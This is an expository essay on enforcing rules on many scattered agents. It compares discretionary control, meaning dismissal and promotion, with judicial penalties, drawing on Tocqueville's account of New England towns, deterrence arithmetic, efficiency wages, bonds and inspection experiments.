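# Enforcing rules on many agents when no central authority can monitor or dismiss them

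## The problem: many agents and no one to watch or dismiss them

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or a body. A legislature is the principal of the local officers who carry out its road law. A company is the principal of its sales staff and of an AI system that orders supplies for it. The principal wants the agent to follow its rules, but the agent usually has some room to depart from them and often stands to gain by doing so.

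Much of the economic writing on principals and agents concerns a principal who is close at hand, sets the agent's pay and can end the arrangement. The problem is harder when the agents are numerous and scattered and no one above them can watch or remove them. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French political writer who travelled through the United States in 1831 and 1832, held that only a superior with discretion to direct and dismiss such agents, or a court that punishes definite offences, can make them obey.

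### What the principal cannot see

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages another person to perform a service and gives that person some authority to make decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes use that authority in ways the principal would not have chosen. To limit this, the principal spends money on monitoring and the agent may spend money on guarantees of good conduct, such as a bond, but some loss usually remains. Jensen and Meckling stress that the problem arises in every organisation, including government bureaus and universities, although they analyse only company managers and investors.

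The word "contract" in that definition must be read loosely, since an elected road officer has signed nothing with the legislature. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, had already counted the state and the governed as an example of agency. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, even treated a careless driver as the agent of the person he hits, though he admitted this might seem an odd use of language. In all these cases, one party chooses an action and another bears the consequences.

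Arrow calls the main difficulty hidden action. It arises when the principal cannot directly observe what the agent does and the result depends partly on something other than the agent. If the result depended only on the agent, the principal could infer the action from it. A road full of holes in April may mean that the officer did nothing all year or that the winter was hard. Arrow separates this from hidden information, where the principal may see the action but lacks the knowledge to tell whether it was the right one. For example, everyone can see that the officer has closed a bridge, but only the officer knows whether the timbers were rotten.

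Economists have fairly good answers to hidden action when a single agent has an attentive principal, who can tie pay to results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the simplest version in *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), its background paper for that year's economics prize. An agent who does not mind risk and has enough money pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps everything the work brings in, so he bears the full cost of his own slackness. If the agent dislikes risk, the principal has to give up some incentive in exchange for some insurance. But these contracts require a principal who measures results and pays accordingly, and a large number of agents can make that impractical. Ross remarks that monitoring numerous agents might be feasible in principle and still not be economically viable. Following two hundred officers, for example, takes a staff of inspectors,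 who are agents themselves and also need monitoring.

A different problem, easy to confuse with this one, is that of an agent whose several principals want different things. A government agency under pressure from a legislature and a president with conflicting aims can play them off against each other and end up doing much as it likes. The quarrel in that case is over which rule the agent ought to follow. With the road officers everyone agrees on the rule, which is that the roads should be in good repair, and the difficulty is getting 200 people to keep it. The principals may still be many, as the users of a road are, so long as they want the same thing. (Their number does some harm even then, because each user can leave the watching to the others.)

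### Seeing, judging and punishing

Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" broadly, to include both observing the agent and controlling him through budgets, pay and operating rules. That is too broad for agents out of reach, because different people may hold the power to observe and the power to control. For these cases, monitoring is better defined as finding out what the agent did, and discipline as rewarding or punishing him for it. Between the two, someone has to judge whether what he did was a breach, given conditions such as a hard winter.

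The complaint that "no one controls" the road officers can describe quite different problems. A farmer who breaks an axle every spring can see that the officer neglects the road but cannot dock his pay. A judge can fine the officer, but he sits in the county town and knows only what witnesses tell him about the road. A minister in the capital might have undisputed power to dismiss officers but never learn which ones deserve it. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. For example, giving more inspectors to a minister who has no power to dismiss anyone does not improve the roads.

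Conduct is observable if someone involved can see it, and verifiable if that person can also prove it to a court. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a principal who can observe an action may still find it hard to describe fully in advance, and that even if he can do both, a court may be unable to verify which action the agent took. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) models pay on the assumption that a worker's contribution to the firm is too complex and subtle for any third party to verify, but that a supervisor on the spot can still assess it. Arrow similarly observes that superiors judge executives on criteria that nobody could have stated beforehand.

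Paying agents according to a measure that anyone can check can lead them to raise it by harmful means. Baker and colleagues describe how Sears, the American retailer, paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops until 1992 according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics raised those profits by misleading customers into repairs they did not need, and California officials prepared to close the shops across the state. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, also used an objective measure, paying workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Because no court can check that opinion, the firm could claim that a worker did badly and keep the money. In the model, only the firm's concern for its reputation as an employer prevents this.

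### The two methods

Discretionary control is enforcement by a superior who gives orders, dismisses and promotes on his own judgment, without having to prove an offence. He can therefore act on conduct that he can observe but cannot prove. His discretion is still limited. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999), following the economist Herbert Simon, describes authority as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set. A superior's set might include moving an officer to a worse district but not sending him to prison.

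A judicial penalty is a sanction that a court imposes after an accuser has proved a defined breach. It requires a rule that existed before the conduct, a person willing to bring the accusation, and conduct that can be verified. It doesn't require a superior, which makes it appealing where local voters choose the officers and the central government has no say. The court judges and punishes breaches, but relies on whoever happens to be near the road to notice them. A superior with discretion can judge and punish breaches himself, but still needs a way to detect them.

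### When a threat deters

Both methods rest largely on threats, and the same arithmetic applies to both. Let g be what the agent gains from a breach, p the chance that punishment follows, and F the loss that the punishment inflicts on him. The agent compares his gain with the loss he can expect on average, which is p × F. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey a literature that runs from eighteenth-century writers such as Jeremy Bentham to Gary Becker's article of 1968 and the several hundred that came after it. In their basic model a person offends only if the gain is larger than the expected loss; if the two are equal he abstains, an assumption they make for simplicity. The threat therefore deters a breach worth g if

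p × F ≥ g

An earlier survey, Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), gives an example similar to road repair. A precaution costs $700, and anyone who skips it faces a 25% chance of a $4,000 fine. The expected fine is $1,000, so taking the precaution is cheaper. A fine of $2,800 would be just enough, since a quarter of that is $700. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection would deter as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance, while requiring less spending on detection.

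A large penalty can make up for a small chance of punishment only up to a point, because a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. Contract theorists ran into a similar limit. The economist James Mirrlees showed in 1975 that a principal can sometimes get close to the ideal result by threatening a very heavy penalty for outcomes that would be very unlikely if the agent had behaved. According to the Academy's paper, later work concentrated on situations where nobody could carry out such a threat.

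The inequality leaves a good deal out. It treats an uncertain loss as equal to its average, but people who dislike risk are easier to deter than this implies. It also treats p and F as independent, though a harsher sentence may make juries less willing to convict and offenders work harder at hiding (Polinsky and Shavell mention both in a footnote). The gain g need not be money, either. An officer who takes pride in his roads gains less by neglecting them, perhaps nothing, and no one has to threaten him. Arrow thought that ethics absorbed in training do much to keep professionals responsible, backed by formal punishments and reputation.

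For a breach to be punished, someone has to see it, someone has to judge that it was a breach, and someone has to act on that judgment. The chance p is the product of the chances of these three steps. If each step follows the one before it half of the time, p is one in eight. If any step never happens, for example because nobody ever brings a case, p is zero and raising F does not help.

The method of enforcement determines what p and F depend on. Under discretionary control, p depends on how often the superior checks, or hears from others who have checked, and on how readily he acts on a suspicion. F is chiefly the job premium, which is how much more the post is worth to the agent than his next best alternative, so dismissal hardly threatens someone who could find an equally good job. Under a judicial penalty, p depends on somebody noticing the breach, bringing the case and winning it; Polinsky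 and Shavell make it depend on the resources the state spends on both finding violators and proving them liable. F is the prison term or the fine, which cannot exceed the offender's wealth. The same agent may therefore be easy to deter by one method and out of reach of the other, since the fine he can pay depends on his savings, while his loss from dismissal depends on his salary.

Polinsky and Shavell find that when detection costs money and the penalty is a fine, the best policy for society generally leaves some harmful acts undeterred, because deterring the last few costs more than it is worth. A principal who tolerates a few bad roads has therefore not necessarily failed.

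### Two hundred road officers

An example with invented numbers lets us compare the methods. A state has 200 local officers, each responsible for the roads of one district. An officer who neglects his roads saves 30 a year in labour and expense, so g is 30. Each officer has assets worth 250. Suppose, as Polinsky and Shavell do in their basic model, that the gain from the breach does not add to what he can pay as a fine, so a court could take at most 250 from him. Suppose also that neglect costs the people of the district well over 30 a year, so the rule is worth having.

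The officer cares about the future, though somewhat less than about the present: he values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. A payment of 1 next year is then worth 0.9 to him today, a payment of 1 the year after is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on. An income of 1 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth

0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

today. The example needs this figure because a fine takes money once, while dismissal takes away a stream of income. Multiplying the yearly loss by 9 puts the two on the same scale. Losing 2 a year for ever from next year weighs as much with this officer as paying 18 now.

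A threat therefore deters a year's neglect only if p × F is at least 30. Both p and F depend on whether the officer faces a superior or a court and on who else uses his road, so the set-up leaves them open. If all 200 officers neglect their roads, they save 6,000 a year in total, but any one officer's 30 would be hard to detect from the capital.

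## Tocqueville's argument that elected officers must answer to courts

In the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835), Tocqueville began his discussion of obedience with the New England town. Such a town had two or three thousand inhabitants and nineteen principal offices. The selectmen ran most of its affairs, the assessors shared out the taxes, and the surveyors looked after the roads. Voters elected these officers at a yearly meeting.

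These officers did the state's business as well as the town's. The Massachusetts legislature voted a tax, and the town's assessors and collector raised it. The legislature required schools, and the town built and ran them. In France, by contrast, the central government's collector gathered the towns' taxes as well as its own.

No official in Boston directed the town officers, inspected their work or punished their mistakes. The legislature partly made up for this by writing very detailed laws that set out the method as well as the aim. If every officer had followed them, the whole state would have run on one plan. Tocqueville therefore asked what could force the officers to follow them.

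### The argument

Tocqueville starts from the claim that society has only two means of making officials obey the law, discretionary control and judicial penalties. In a draft note, he wrote that the administrative method acts on the cause and the judicial method on the effect. If something blocks a public road, an executive has it removed, while a court reaches the same end indirectly by fining whoever put it there.

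Tocqueville then argues that the right to direct an officer depends on the right to dismiss him if he disobeys, or to promote him if he does well. Without either power, the officer can ignore orders without consequence. But nobody can dismiss or promote an elected officer, who keeps his post until his term ends. Where voters fill every office, no one can hold both the power to command and the power to punish, so there can be no real hierarchy.

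That leaves the courts. They also have an advantage that a superior lacks, because a fine puts pressure on an officer while leaving him in the post that the voters gave him. In Tocqueville's view only a court can make an elected officer obey without violating the right of the voter. He concludes that a country which extends election must also extend judicial power over the people elected, or the state will end in anarchy or servitude. (His father found this sentence abstract. His friend and travelling companion Gustave de Beaumont called it excellent and told him not to listen to paternal advice.)

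In Henry Reeve's early English translation, Tocqueville says judicial power should increase "in the exact ratio" of elective offices. The original French word, *corrélative*, means that the two should increase together but does not imply a fixed proportion.

Tocqueville had French readers in mind. He thought that governments see electing officers and subjecting them to judges as two separate concessions, and fear both. Because the public presses harder for elections, governments grant those and leave elected officers independent of the courts, although subjecting officers to judges is the only counterweight to electing them. France was debating this at the time, and Tocqueville's papers include a newspaper report of a February 1834 debate in which the deputy Odilon Barrot defended the independence of the towns against a government that wanted its prefects to keep strict control of the mayors.

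### How Massachusetts made its towns obey

The judges in Tocqueville's account are justices of the peace, an office the Americans adopted from England. A justice was a well-informed citizen who did not have to be a lawyer. The governor of Massachusetts appointed justices in each county for seven years and could not remove them once appointed. Three of them formed the county's Court of Sessions, which met twice a year.

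This court was also an administrative body. It saw to the county's roads, prisons and courthouses and prepared the county budget, which the legislature then voted on. But it nearly always acted as a court when it dealt with the towns.

A town could try to escape a state tax by not electing assessors, which left nobody to divide the tax among the inhabitants. The Court of Sessions then imposed a heavy fine on the town, and the county sheriff collected it from all the inhabitants, including those who had hoped to save money. If the town still refused to elect assessors, the court appointed them itself, with the same powers as elected ones.

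The law on roads worked less directly. Each town had to keep its roads in good condition, but the inhabitants voted on the money and might refuse it. If they did, the law authorised the road surveyor to raise the money without a vote. It also made him personally answerable for the state of the roads, so private individuals could take him before the Court of Sessions. He could avoid this by levying the money on his neighbours, so the court could make the whole town obey by threatening the surveyor alone.

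This method works only if the officer can be penalized and has the power to fix the problem. If the legislature had made the surveyor liable without letting him raise money, it would have punished him for his neighbours' vote against funding repairs, and the road would have stayed unrepaired.

The rules in these examples are easy to judge. Three justices who consider the matter twice a year can establish whether a town has named its assessors. Tocqueville remarks that a town's legal duties were generally clear and simple. He also thought that an administrative command had more force as a court judgment, because people respect legal forms. He found it much harder to see how a court could make individual officers obey.

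### Lack of zeal, neglect and forbidden acts

According to Tocqueville, an officer can fail in his duty by doing what the law requires without energy or zeal, by not doing it, or by doing something the law forbids. A court can deal with only the last two, because it needs a definite fact to judge. If the selectmen omit the formalities the law prescribes for a town election, for example, the court can fine them.

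A court cannot punish an officer who obeys every instruction slowly and stupidly, because no single act of his is an offence. To prove that he lacked zeal, someone would have to watch him continuously, and the Court of Sessions did not inspect anyone. It judged only the cases brought before it, so enforcement depended on accusers, and in some cases the law offered informers half of the fine. Even if the court had known of the officer's slackness, it could not have dismissed him, because it had not appointed him. Tocqueville did not expect judicial penalties to produce good administration. He wrote that only a discretionary power of removal can secure "enlightened and active obedience".

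Tocqueville says the French obtained this kind of obedience through a hierarchy of officials, and the Americans through elections. In a note he wrote, "Elections deal with negligence; the courts, with misdeed." Even when no judge could define a town officer's failings, the voters could end his career at the next annual election. An early draft adds that they could do so without telling him why.

Tocqueville holds that the elected magistrate has nothing to hope or fear except from the voters. Reeve's translation leaves out the exception and so reverses the meaning, stating that the magistrate "has nothing either to expect or to fear from his constituents". This error makes the chapter seem to contradict itself, because a few pages later the same magistrate must appear each year before a tribunal from which there is no appeal. The French reads "n'a rien à attendre ni à craindre que des électeurs",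 where *ne … rien … que* means "nothing except". James T. Schleifer translates the passage correctly in the critical edition that Eduardo Nolla edited for the Liberty Fund in 2010.

### What an elected officer has to fear from the voters

With the translation corrected, the claim that nobody can dismiss an elected officer looks weaker. Officers serve terms of only one year, and voters can then turn them out without having to prove anything, which is very close to discretionary control.

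Tocqueville explains that a New England town had no council and that the voters directed its officers themselves. Selectmen who wanted to found a school had to call a meeting, explain the need and the cost, and let the inhabitants decide on the site and the tax. In the town's own affairs, then, the officers had a superior who could direct them and, once a year, dismiss them.

But Tocqueville makes an exception for the execution of state laws, where the selectmen took their duties from the legislature and did not need the town's permission. The town still decided who kept his post. An elected officer is therefore protected only from dismissal by the body whose law he is executing, and Tocqueville's argument depends only on this narrower claim.

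The difference is harmless as long as the voters want the officer to keep the law. People who break their axles on a bad road have every reason to vote against the surveyor. But if an assessor values his neighbours' farms too low for a state tax, the town pays less than its share and the other towns pay more, so his neighbours have a reason to re-elect him. The division of labour between voters and courts in Tocqueville's note does not cover this case, where the officer's principals want different things. The voters will not punish the assessor's negligence because they profit from it, and a court could act if he had made no valuation at all, but not if he had made a careless one.

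Elections also deter only officers who want to stay in office. The road officer in the earlier example saves 30 a year by neglect and counts a permanent yearly loss at nine times its amount. If his post is worth 10 a year more to him than his next best occupation, and he could otherwise count on keeping it, losing it would cost him 90 in today's terms. The prospect of defeat then deters him if neglect raises the chance of it by at least one in three. If the post is worth no more to him than his next best occupation, even certain defeat does not deter him.

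Some Massachusetts officers may have had little fear of losing an election. Tocqueville reports that the law fined inhabitants who refused a town office, and a man who took a post to avoid a fine would probably not mind losing it. But most of the offices carried some pay, and Tocqueville thought that people sought esteem and influence mainly in the town. A surveyor might therefore dread the disgrace of defeat more than the loss of income. We cannot tell from his account how many officers felt this way.

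Whether an elected officer can be removed before the term ends depends on the law. Tocqueville says that elective offices are by nature irrevocable until then, but many American states later allowed voters to recall an officer mid-term. Recall lets voters remove an officer sooner, but it does not help the state against a town that is content with its officer.

Promotion raises a smaller difficulty. One French printing of the chapter makes the remark about hoping and fearing conditional on *all* public offices being elective. The condition makes sense because an elected officer can hope for an appointive office if there are any. The governor of Massachusetts appointed the justices of the peace, so a selectman who wanted to become one had some reason to please him. Tocqueville's father, Hervé, who read the manuscript, objected that his son could not say so positively that the inhabitants chose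 their administrators when he had just explained that the governor appointed the justices.

### Whether there are only two methods

Tocqueville asserts without argument that society has only two means of enforcing obedience, though he describes several others in the same chapter.

When a town failed to name its assessors, the Court of Sessions named them itself, without punishing or dismissing anyone. Similarly, an applicant for a licence needed a certificate of good conduct from the selectmen, but if they refused it, he could complain to the court, which could grant the licence anyway. A principal who can step in like this does not need to frighten the agent. The method suits single acts, such as an appointment or a permit, better than work like mending a county's roads, which three justices could hardly do themselves.

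Pay was another way to make officers do their work. According to Tocqueville, town officers received no fixed salary but were paid for each official act. An officer who did nothing earned nothing, and no superior had to give an order and no one had to sue. The weakness of such fees, as with the repair commissions at Sears, is that they reward the number of acts and not the care taken over them.

A state can also use money to influence whole institutions. In New York, the regents visited the colleges and reported on them every year. Tocqueville calls their supervision "not illusory" because a college needed a charter, which the legislature granted only on the regents' advice, and because the regents distributed the yearly income of a state education fund. They could not dismiss a college's staff, but they did not have to go to court to enforce their will. The heads of a college were not elected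 town officers, but a state could treat its towns the same way.

The list could work if discretionary control covered every reward and punishment that a superior can hand out on his own judgment, including the regents' grants. It would then cover all punishments that an authority imposes from above, since the authority either has to prove a breach to a court first or does not. The list still omits stepping in, payment by the act, and punishment by the other agents. It also omits willing obedience, which is odd given how much Tocqueville emphasized the New Englander's attachment to his town.

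Sixty years after Tocqueville, the American scholar Frank Goodnow distinguished administrative, judicial and legislative control over officials in *Comparative Administrative Law*, first published in 1893. Higher officials exercise administrative control. Goodnow lists several forms it takes in England, including approving local decisions in advance, auditing accounts, disciplining local staff, inspecting, and granting money. Judicial control includes criminal prosecution, suits for damages, and special remedies from the higher courts. Both are broader than the corresponding methods in Tocqueville, where administrative control rests on dismissal and judicial control mainly on fines.

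Tocqueville's two methods do not include legislative control, although he shows the Massachusetts legislature at work throughout. The legislature can rewrite an officer's duties, and Goodnow counts legislative action among the ways an official can lose his post. But it is poorly suited to dealing with one idle surveyor among hundreds, because it works mostly through general laws and would first have to find out about him.

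### How well Tocqueville knew New England

Tocqueville took his description of the Massachusetts system largely from law books. His footnotes cite the collected laws of the state and a handbook called *The Town Officer*. In 1834, back in Paris, he wanted an American to help him with such material for two or three hours a day, and the American legation recommended Francis Lippitt. Lippitt later said that he read and summarised books, newspaper cuttings and legal collections. In the notes to the critical edition, Nolla gives more weight to Tocqueville's conversations with another American, Theodore Sedgwick.

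The footnotes contain small errors that do not affect the argument. Tocqueville dates the same act on assessors to 20 February 1786 in one note and 20 February 1787 in another, and Nolla corrects several page numbers and a conversion of dollars into francs.

Tocqueville's reliance on statutes matters more, because a statute shows what a court was entitled to do, but not how often the court did it or whether the system still worked the same way a generation later. The road law that made the surveyor liable dated from 1787, forty-four years before Tocqueville arrived in America. He gives no count of towns fined or surveyors sued, so his chapter is good evidence of how the legislature meant the system to work but weak evidence that the threat of a fine kept the roads in repair. He wrote that he knew of no people with better town roads, but an active town meeting might have produced the same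 roads without the court.

Tocqueville also generalised from the state he knew best. He described the system of fines as common to the whole Union, though he added that town life grew weaker towards the south and that in some southern states, such as Tennessee, county magistrates ran the entire administration. His father asked what became of the celebrated town spirit there.

Goodnow's work supports the central point about hierarchy. Writing about the whole country in the 1890s, he still listed the lack of central administrative control among the general features of American local government.

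### Orders without the power to dismiss

New York provides a test of the claim that the right to direct officers is useless without the right to dismiss them. State officials could supervise and instruct some local officers but, as Tocqueville notes, had no right to reward or punish them. In 1830 the superintendent of schools complained to the legislature that several local school commissioners had not sent him their accounts, although he had reminded them. He wrote that if it happened again, he would have to prosecute them. He could not make them obey, so he fell back on the courts, much as one would expect from the claim. The state's regents had more success with the colleges because the regents controlled money. It seems that a superior needs direct control over some reward or punishment, which can be something other than dismissal.

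Goodnow found the same pattern higher up, among the heads of government departments. Federal department heads followed the President's direction because he could remove them. *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* recounts that Congress gave him the sole right of removal only after a long debate and by the narrowest of majorities. In most states, voters elected the department heads for fixed terms, and the governor usually could not remove them. Each could run his department much as he saw fit, so long as he was not corrupt.

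The same comparison also casts doubt on the warning of anarchy or servitude. Goodnow reports that quarrels between governors and independent heads of departments fairly often brought administration to a complete stop, which is a serious failure but far short of the collapse of the state. Tocqueville himself does not describe New York as sliding into anarchy or servitude, even though it used judicial penalties less than other states did, let fewer people prosecute, and had mostly weak central supervision.

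Tocqueville also allowed that a government would want to be able to choose and remove the officials who handled its essential business, and he thought the American states could easily introduce stronger means of control when they needed them. Massachusetts eventually did something similar. According to *Administrative Control in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (Lambie, 1924), the state reorganised its administrative departments between 1918 and 1923 and set up a powerful Commission on Administration and Finance.

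## Discretionary control: orders, dismissal and promotion

A court has to wait until a road officer breaks a definite rule, but a superior can make the rule up as he goes along. If he suspects that an officer is idle, he can order him to drain one particular stretch of road before the harvest, and ask a carter in September whether it is dry. Idleness in general is hard to observe, while an undrained stretch of road is easy to observe, so specific orders make an idle agent easier to catch. (They also take up the superior's time, since he has to know the road well enough to give them.)

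If three farmers complain to an officer's superior but refuse to testify, and the officer's excuse about a hard winter is unconvincing, no court would convict him. But a superior who thinks the officer is probably slacking can replace him. The superior can thus act against the slow, grudging obedience that Tocqueville thought no judge could punish.

### The dismissal condition

Let q be the chance that the superior notices a year's neglect and dismisses the officer for it. Let v be the yearly job premium of an officer who looks after his roads properly. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight he gives next year's income relative to this year's.

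An officer who neglects his roads gains g this year. With chance q, he then loses v next year and in every year after that. A loss of v a year for ever, starting next year, weighs as much with him today as a single loss of v × δ/(1 − δ), so neglect does not pay if

g ≤ q × v × δ/(1 − δ)

This is the same inequality, p × F ≥ g, with the lost premiums replacing the fine. The threshold is the same for an officer who plans to neglect his roads every year until someone catches him, because each further year of neglect brings the same risk as well as the same gain.

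For the road officer, g is 30 and δ is 0.9, so the condition is 30 ≤ q × v × 9. The post must carry a premium of at least 13.3 a year if the superior notices neglect one time in four, and at least 66.7 if he notices it one time in twenty. For all 200 officers, the premiums total about 2,700 a year in the first case and 13,300 in the second. A state that relies on premiums should therefore be willing to spend up to about 10,700 a year on inspection to raise the chance of noticing neglect from one in twenty to one in four.

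Less patient officers also need a larger premium. An officer who valued next year's income at only half of this year's would need a premium of 120, even if a superior noticed neglect one time in four.

In his last year, an officer has no future premiums to lose, so no premium deters him, however large. Deterrence is also weaker in the years leading up to it. With a premium of 20 and a one-in-four chance of dismissal, an officer who expects to stay indefinitely has an expected loss of 45 from neglecting his roads and a gain of 30, so he keeps them in repair. If he knows when he will retire, working back from the final year shows that he neglects them for his last six years in the post, because too few premiums are left to outweigh the gain.

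### Premiums, pensions and bonds

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, addressed the problem of police officers and inspectors who could take bribes to ignore violations. They proposed paying these officials more than they could earn elsewhere, with a larger premium when the bribes are larger and when corruption is harder to detect. To deter corruption in the last year of service, they added a pension that a dismissed official forfeits. To offset the cost, they proposed charging the official an entrance fee on appointment. In effect, he posts a bond, draws the interest on it as his yearly premium, and gets the bond back as a pension if he has stayed honest.

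Under this scheme, the officer in the road example pays in 120 when he takes the post and gets it back when he retires, unless he forfeits it for neglect. If the superior notices neglect one time in four, an officer who neglects his duty has an expected loss of 30, even in his last year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the premium of 13.3 a year that we found above is the interest he needs to be no worse off for paying in the 120. The premium then costs the state little or nothing, because it is only interest on the officer's own money.

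However, if the superior notices neglect only one time in twenty, the bond has to be 600, but the officer has only 250. A bond works only if the agent is rich enough or the superior watches closely enough. Collateral posted for an AI agent would be a bond of this kind, with the same limit.

In 1984 Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz analysed what happens when every employer pays an efficiency wage, which is a wage higher than the employer needs to fill the job, paid to discourage slacking by making workers afraid of losing it. If all employers paid the same premium, a dismissed worker who found another job immediately would lose nothing. But employers hire fewer people at the higher wage, so some people are out of work at any time. A dismissed worker joins them for a while, and workers fear that period without pay. The job premium therefore depends on the labour market as well as the salary.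 For example, dismissal is a weak threat to a road officer when every district is short of officers.

### Why firms watch their workers instead of taking large bonds

If bonds are so cheap, it is odd that employers monitor workers at all. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) sets out this puzzle in a small model. A worker gains 1 by slacking. If the firm catches him, it keeps his bond b and does not pay his wage w, and he takes another job at the going wage r. He works honestly if p × (w + b − r) is at least 1, where p is the chance of being caught. The firm can raise p by spending money on monitoring, but it has some small chance of catching him even if it spends nothing. Its cheapest option is to spend nothing on monitoring, pay the going wage and ask for an enormous bond. If it catches one slacker in a thousand by accident, the bond should be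 a thousand times what he gains by slacking. Honest workers have no reason to object, because they get the bond back.

Firms monitor their employees extensively, although they could check a few and punish cheats severely. According to Dickens and colleagues, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and businesses were spending some $12 billion a year on security. The Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Firms also look at every expense claim, at least briefly. Even so, estimates of employee theft ran from $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

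Firms may monitor workers closely instead of requiring large bonds because workers can't afford them. But then firms would take whatever money new workers had as a bond, or at least pay them nothing at first, and they rarely do either. Another possible reason is that close monitoring protects honest workers from losing a bond by mistake. Dickens and colleagues doubt this too, because workers were objecting strongly to more accurate monitoring by computer.

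A better reason is that the firm might keep the bond of someone who had done nothing wrong. Giving forfeited bonds to charity would not solve this, because the firm could still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepted lower pay. Baker and colleagues found the same danger in bonuses that rest on a manager's opinion. Dickens and colleagues accept that this danger limits bonds to some extent, but doubt that it is the main limit. If it were, large firms with reputations to protect could take bigger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, but large firms pay more.

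Another reason is legal. American and English courts will not enforce a contract term that makes one side pay far more than the loss it caused. When the chance of detection is small, a bond has to be many times the loss to deter, so a court would probably refuse to let the firm keep it. Yet courts usually treat dismissal as an ordinary business decision about someone who may well slack again, not as a penalty, even if the worker loses more in seniority pay than his slackness ever cost the firm. A superior can therefore use dismissal to impose a loss that he could not collect under a contract, which is an advantage where breaches are hard to detect. Dickens and colleagues add that few employment cases have depended on the rule about penalties. There should have been more if the rule often constrained firms.

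Morale may be the main reason firms avoid harsh penalties and large bonds. Managers are reluctant to ruin someone over a small offence, and a firm that demands a large bond shows new workers that it does not trust them. Many people do more than their contracts require, and a firm that threatens all of them to stop a few may lose more than it gains.

Critics of efficiency wages raised the related objection that a firm paying a premium could take it back by selling places in the queue for the job. Dickens and colleagues reply that such a firm would find it harder to recruit, and they cite a survey in which a large majority thought it unfair to auction a job among qualified applicants. A worker who has bought his job at full price may also feel that he owes his employer nothing. Dickens and colleagues admit that none of this shows that firms pay efficiency wages, but it does explain why a firm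 might both pay a premium and monitor its workers.

### Choosing whom to inspect

The Pollution Control Board in the Indian state of Gujarat has too few qualified staff to visit all the factories it regulates, so it has used its own judgment about which ones to inspect. Officials could use this discretion to leave their friends alone. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what would happen if the Board carried out more inspections but could not choose where the extra ones went.

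J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials of public policy, describes the experiment's design. The researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. Each chosen plant was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the following three quarters, or about three inspections a year. The other 479 plants were the comparison group.

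The chosen plants got more than twice as many inspections as the others, but their compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra visits went to the wrong plants, because they turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the Board chose for itself. To check this, they used the experiment to estimate a model of a regulator that has some idea of which plants are dirty and sends its inspectors accordingly. They found that half of the plants received fewer than one of the Board's own inspections a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections that the Board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

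The threefold difference comes from the model, because the trial had no group of plants that received extra inspections of the Board's own choosing. It is therefore less secure than the finding that random inspections did little. The Board's judgment was better than random selection, but that is a low standard. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board had poor information about which plants polluted most, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

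The experiment concerns discretion over whom to inspect, not whom to dismiss. The Board did not employ the plants, although the law let it close them or cut off their utilities. For the road officers, the result applies to q, the chance of catching an idle officer. A superior who knows which officers are likely to be idle can raise q without hiring more inspectors.

When the premium is small, a superior can do better by concentrating inspections on some officers, even if he knows nothing about them individually. Suppose he can make 50 visits a year and a visit always reveals neglect. If he spreads the visits evenly over 200 officers, each faces a one in four chance of a visit. With a premium of 5, the expected loss is 11.25, well below 30, and everyone neglects his roads. If he instead announces that he will watch only 75 named officers, each of them faces a two in three chance and an expected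 loss of 30, and all 75 do their work. With a premium of 13.3, spreading the visits evenly is better because it deters all 200 officers, while concentrating them would leave 125 free to do nothing.

### Promotion

Promotion lets superiors influence people they can't dismiss or who wouldn't much mind being dismissed. Kalmenovitz (2020) studied every enforcement lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, from 2002 to 2017. He obtained their pay, grade and tenure through freedom-of-information requests and collected their cases from more than 3,000 court documents. Lawyers with heavier enforcement caseloads were promoted faster and more often. He reasoned that lawyers should therefore enforce more when promotion brings a larger pay rise.

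Able lawyers may bring more cases and impress their superiors in other ways, so the link between caseloads and promotion does not by itself show that the prospect of promotion made anyone work harder. A caseload is also easy to count, so the lawyers might prefer several simple cases to one difficult one, much as the Sears mechanics preferred repairs that customers would authorise.

The arithmetic is the same as for dismissal. Suppose a higher post is worth z more a year, and a year's neglect lowers an officer's chance of getting it by one in ten. He keeps his roads in repair if 0.1 × z × 9 is at least 30, so z must be at least 33.3. But with only four vacancies a year for 200 officers, the average officer's chance is one in fifty. Even if neglect eliminated that chance, the higher post would have to be worth 167 more a year to keep him at work on his roads. Promotion is therefore a strong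 incentive for the few officers who are close to getting it and a weak one for most others. It has no effect on those who have reached the top or do not want to rise.

### Dismissal at a distance: the East India Company

The English East India Company's directors in London managed employees, called servants, in Asia. They could not watch a servant buy cloth in Bengal, and their letters took months to reach him. Discretionary control should have failed under these conditions if it required a superior nearby.

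Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that the Company enforced its contracts with its servants effectively by combining dismissal with private trade. Servants did business for the Company and also used its resources to trade on their own account, so a servant who was dismissed lost much more than his salary. Hejeebu finds that neither salaries nor the bonds servants gave before they were employed did much to make the contracts work.

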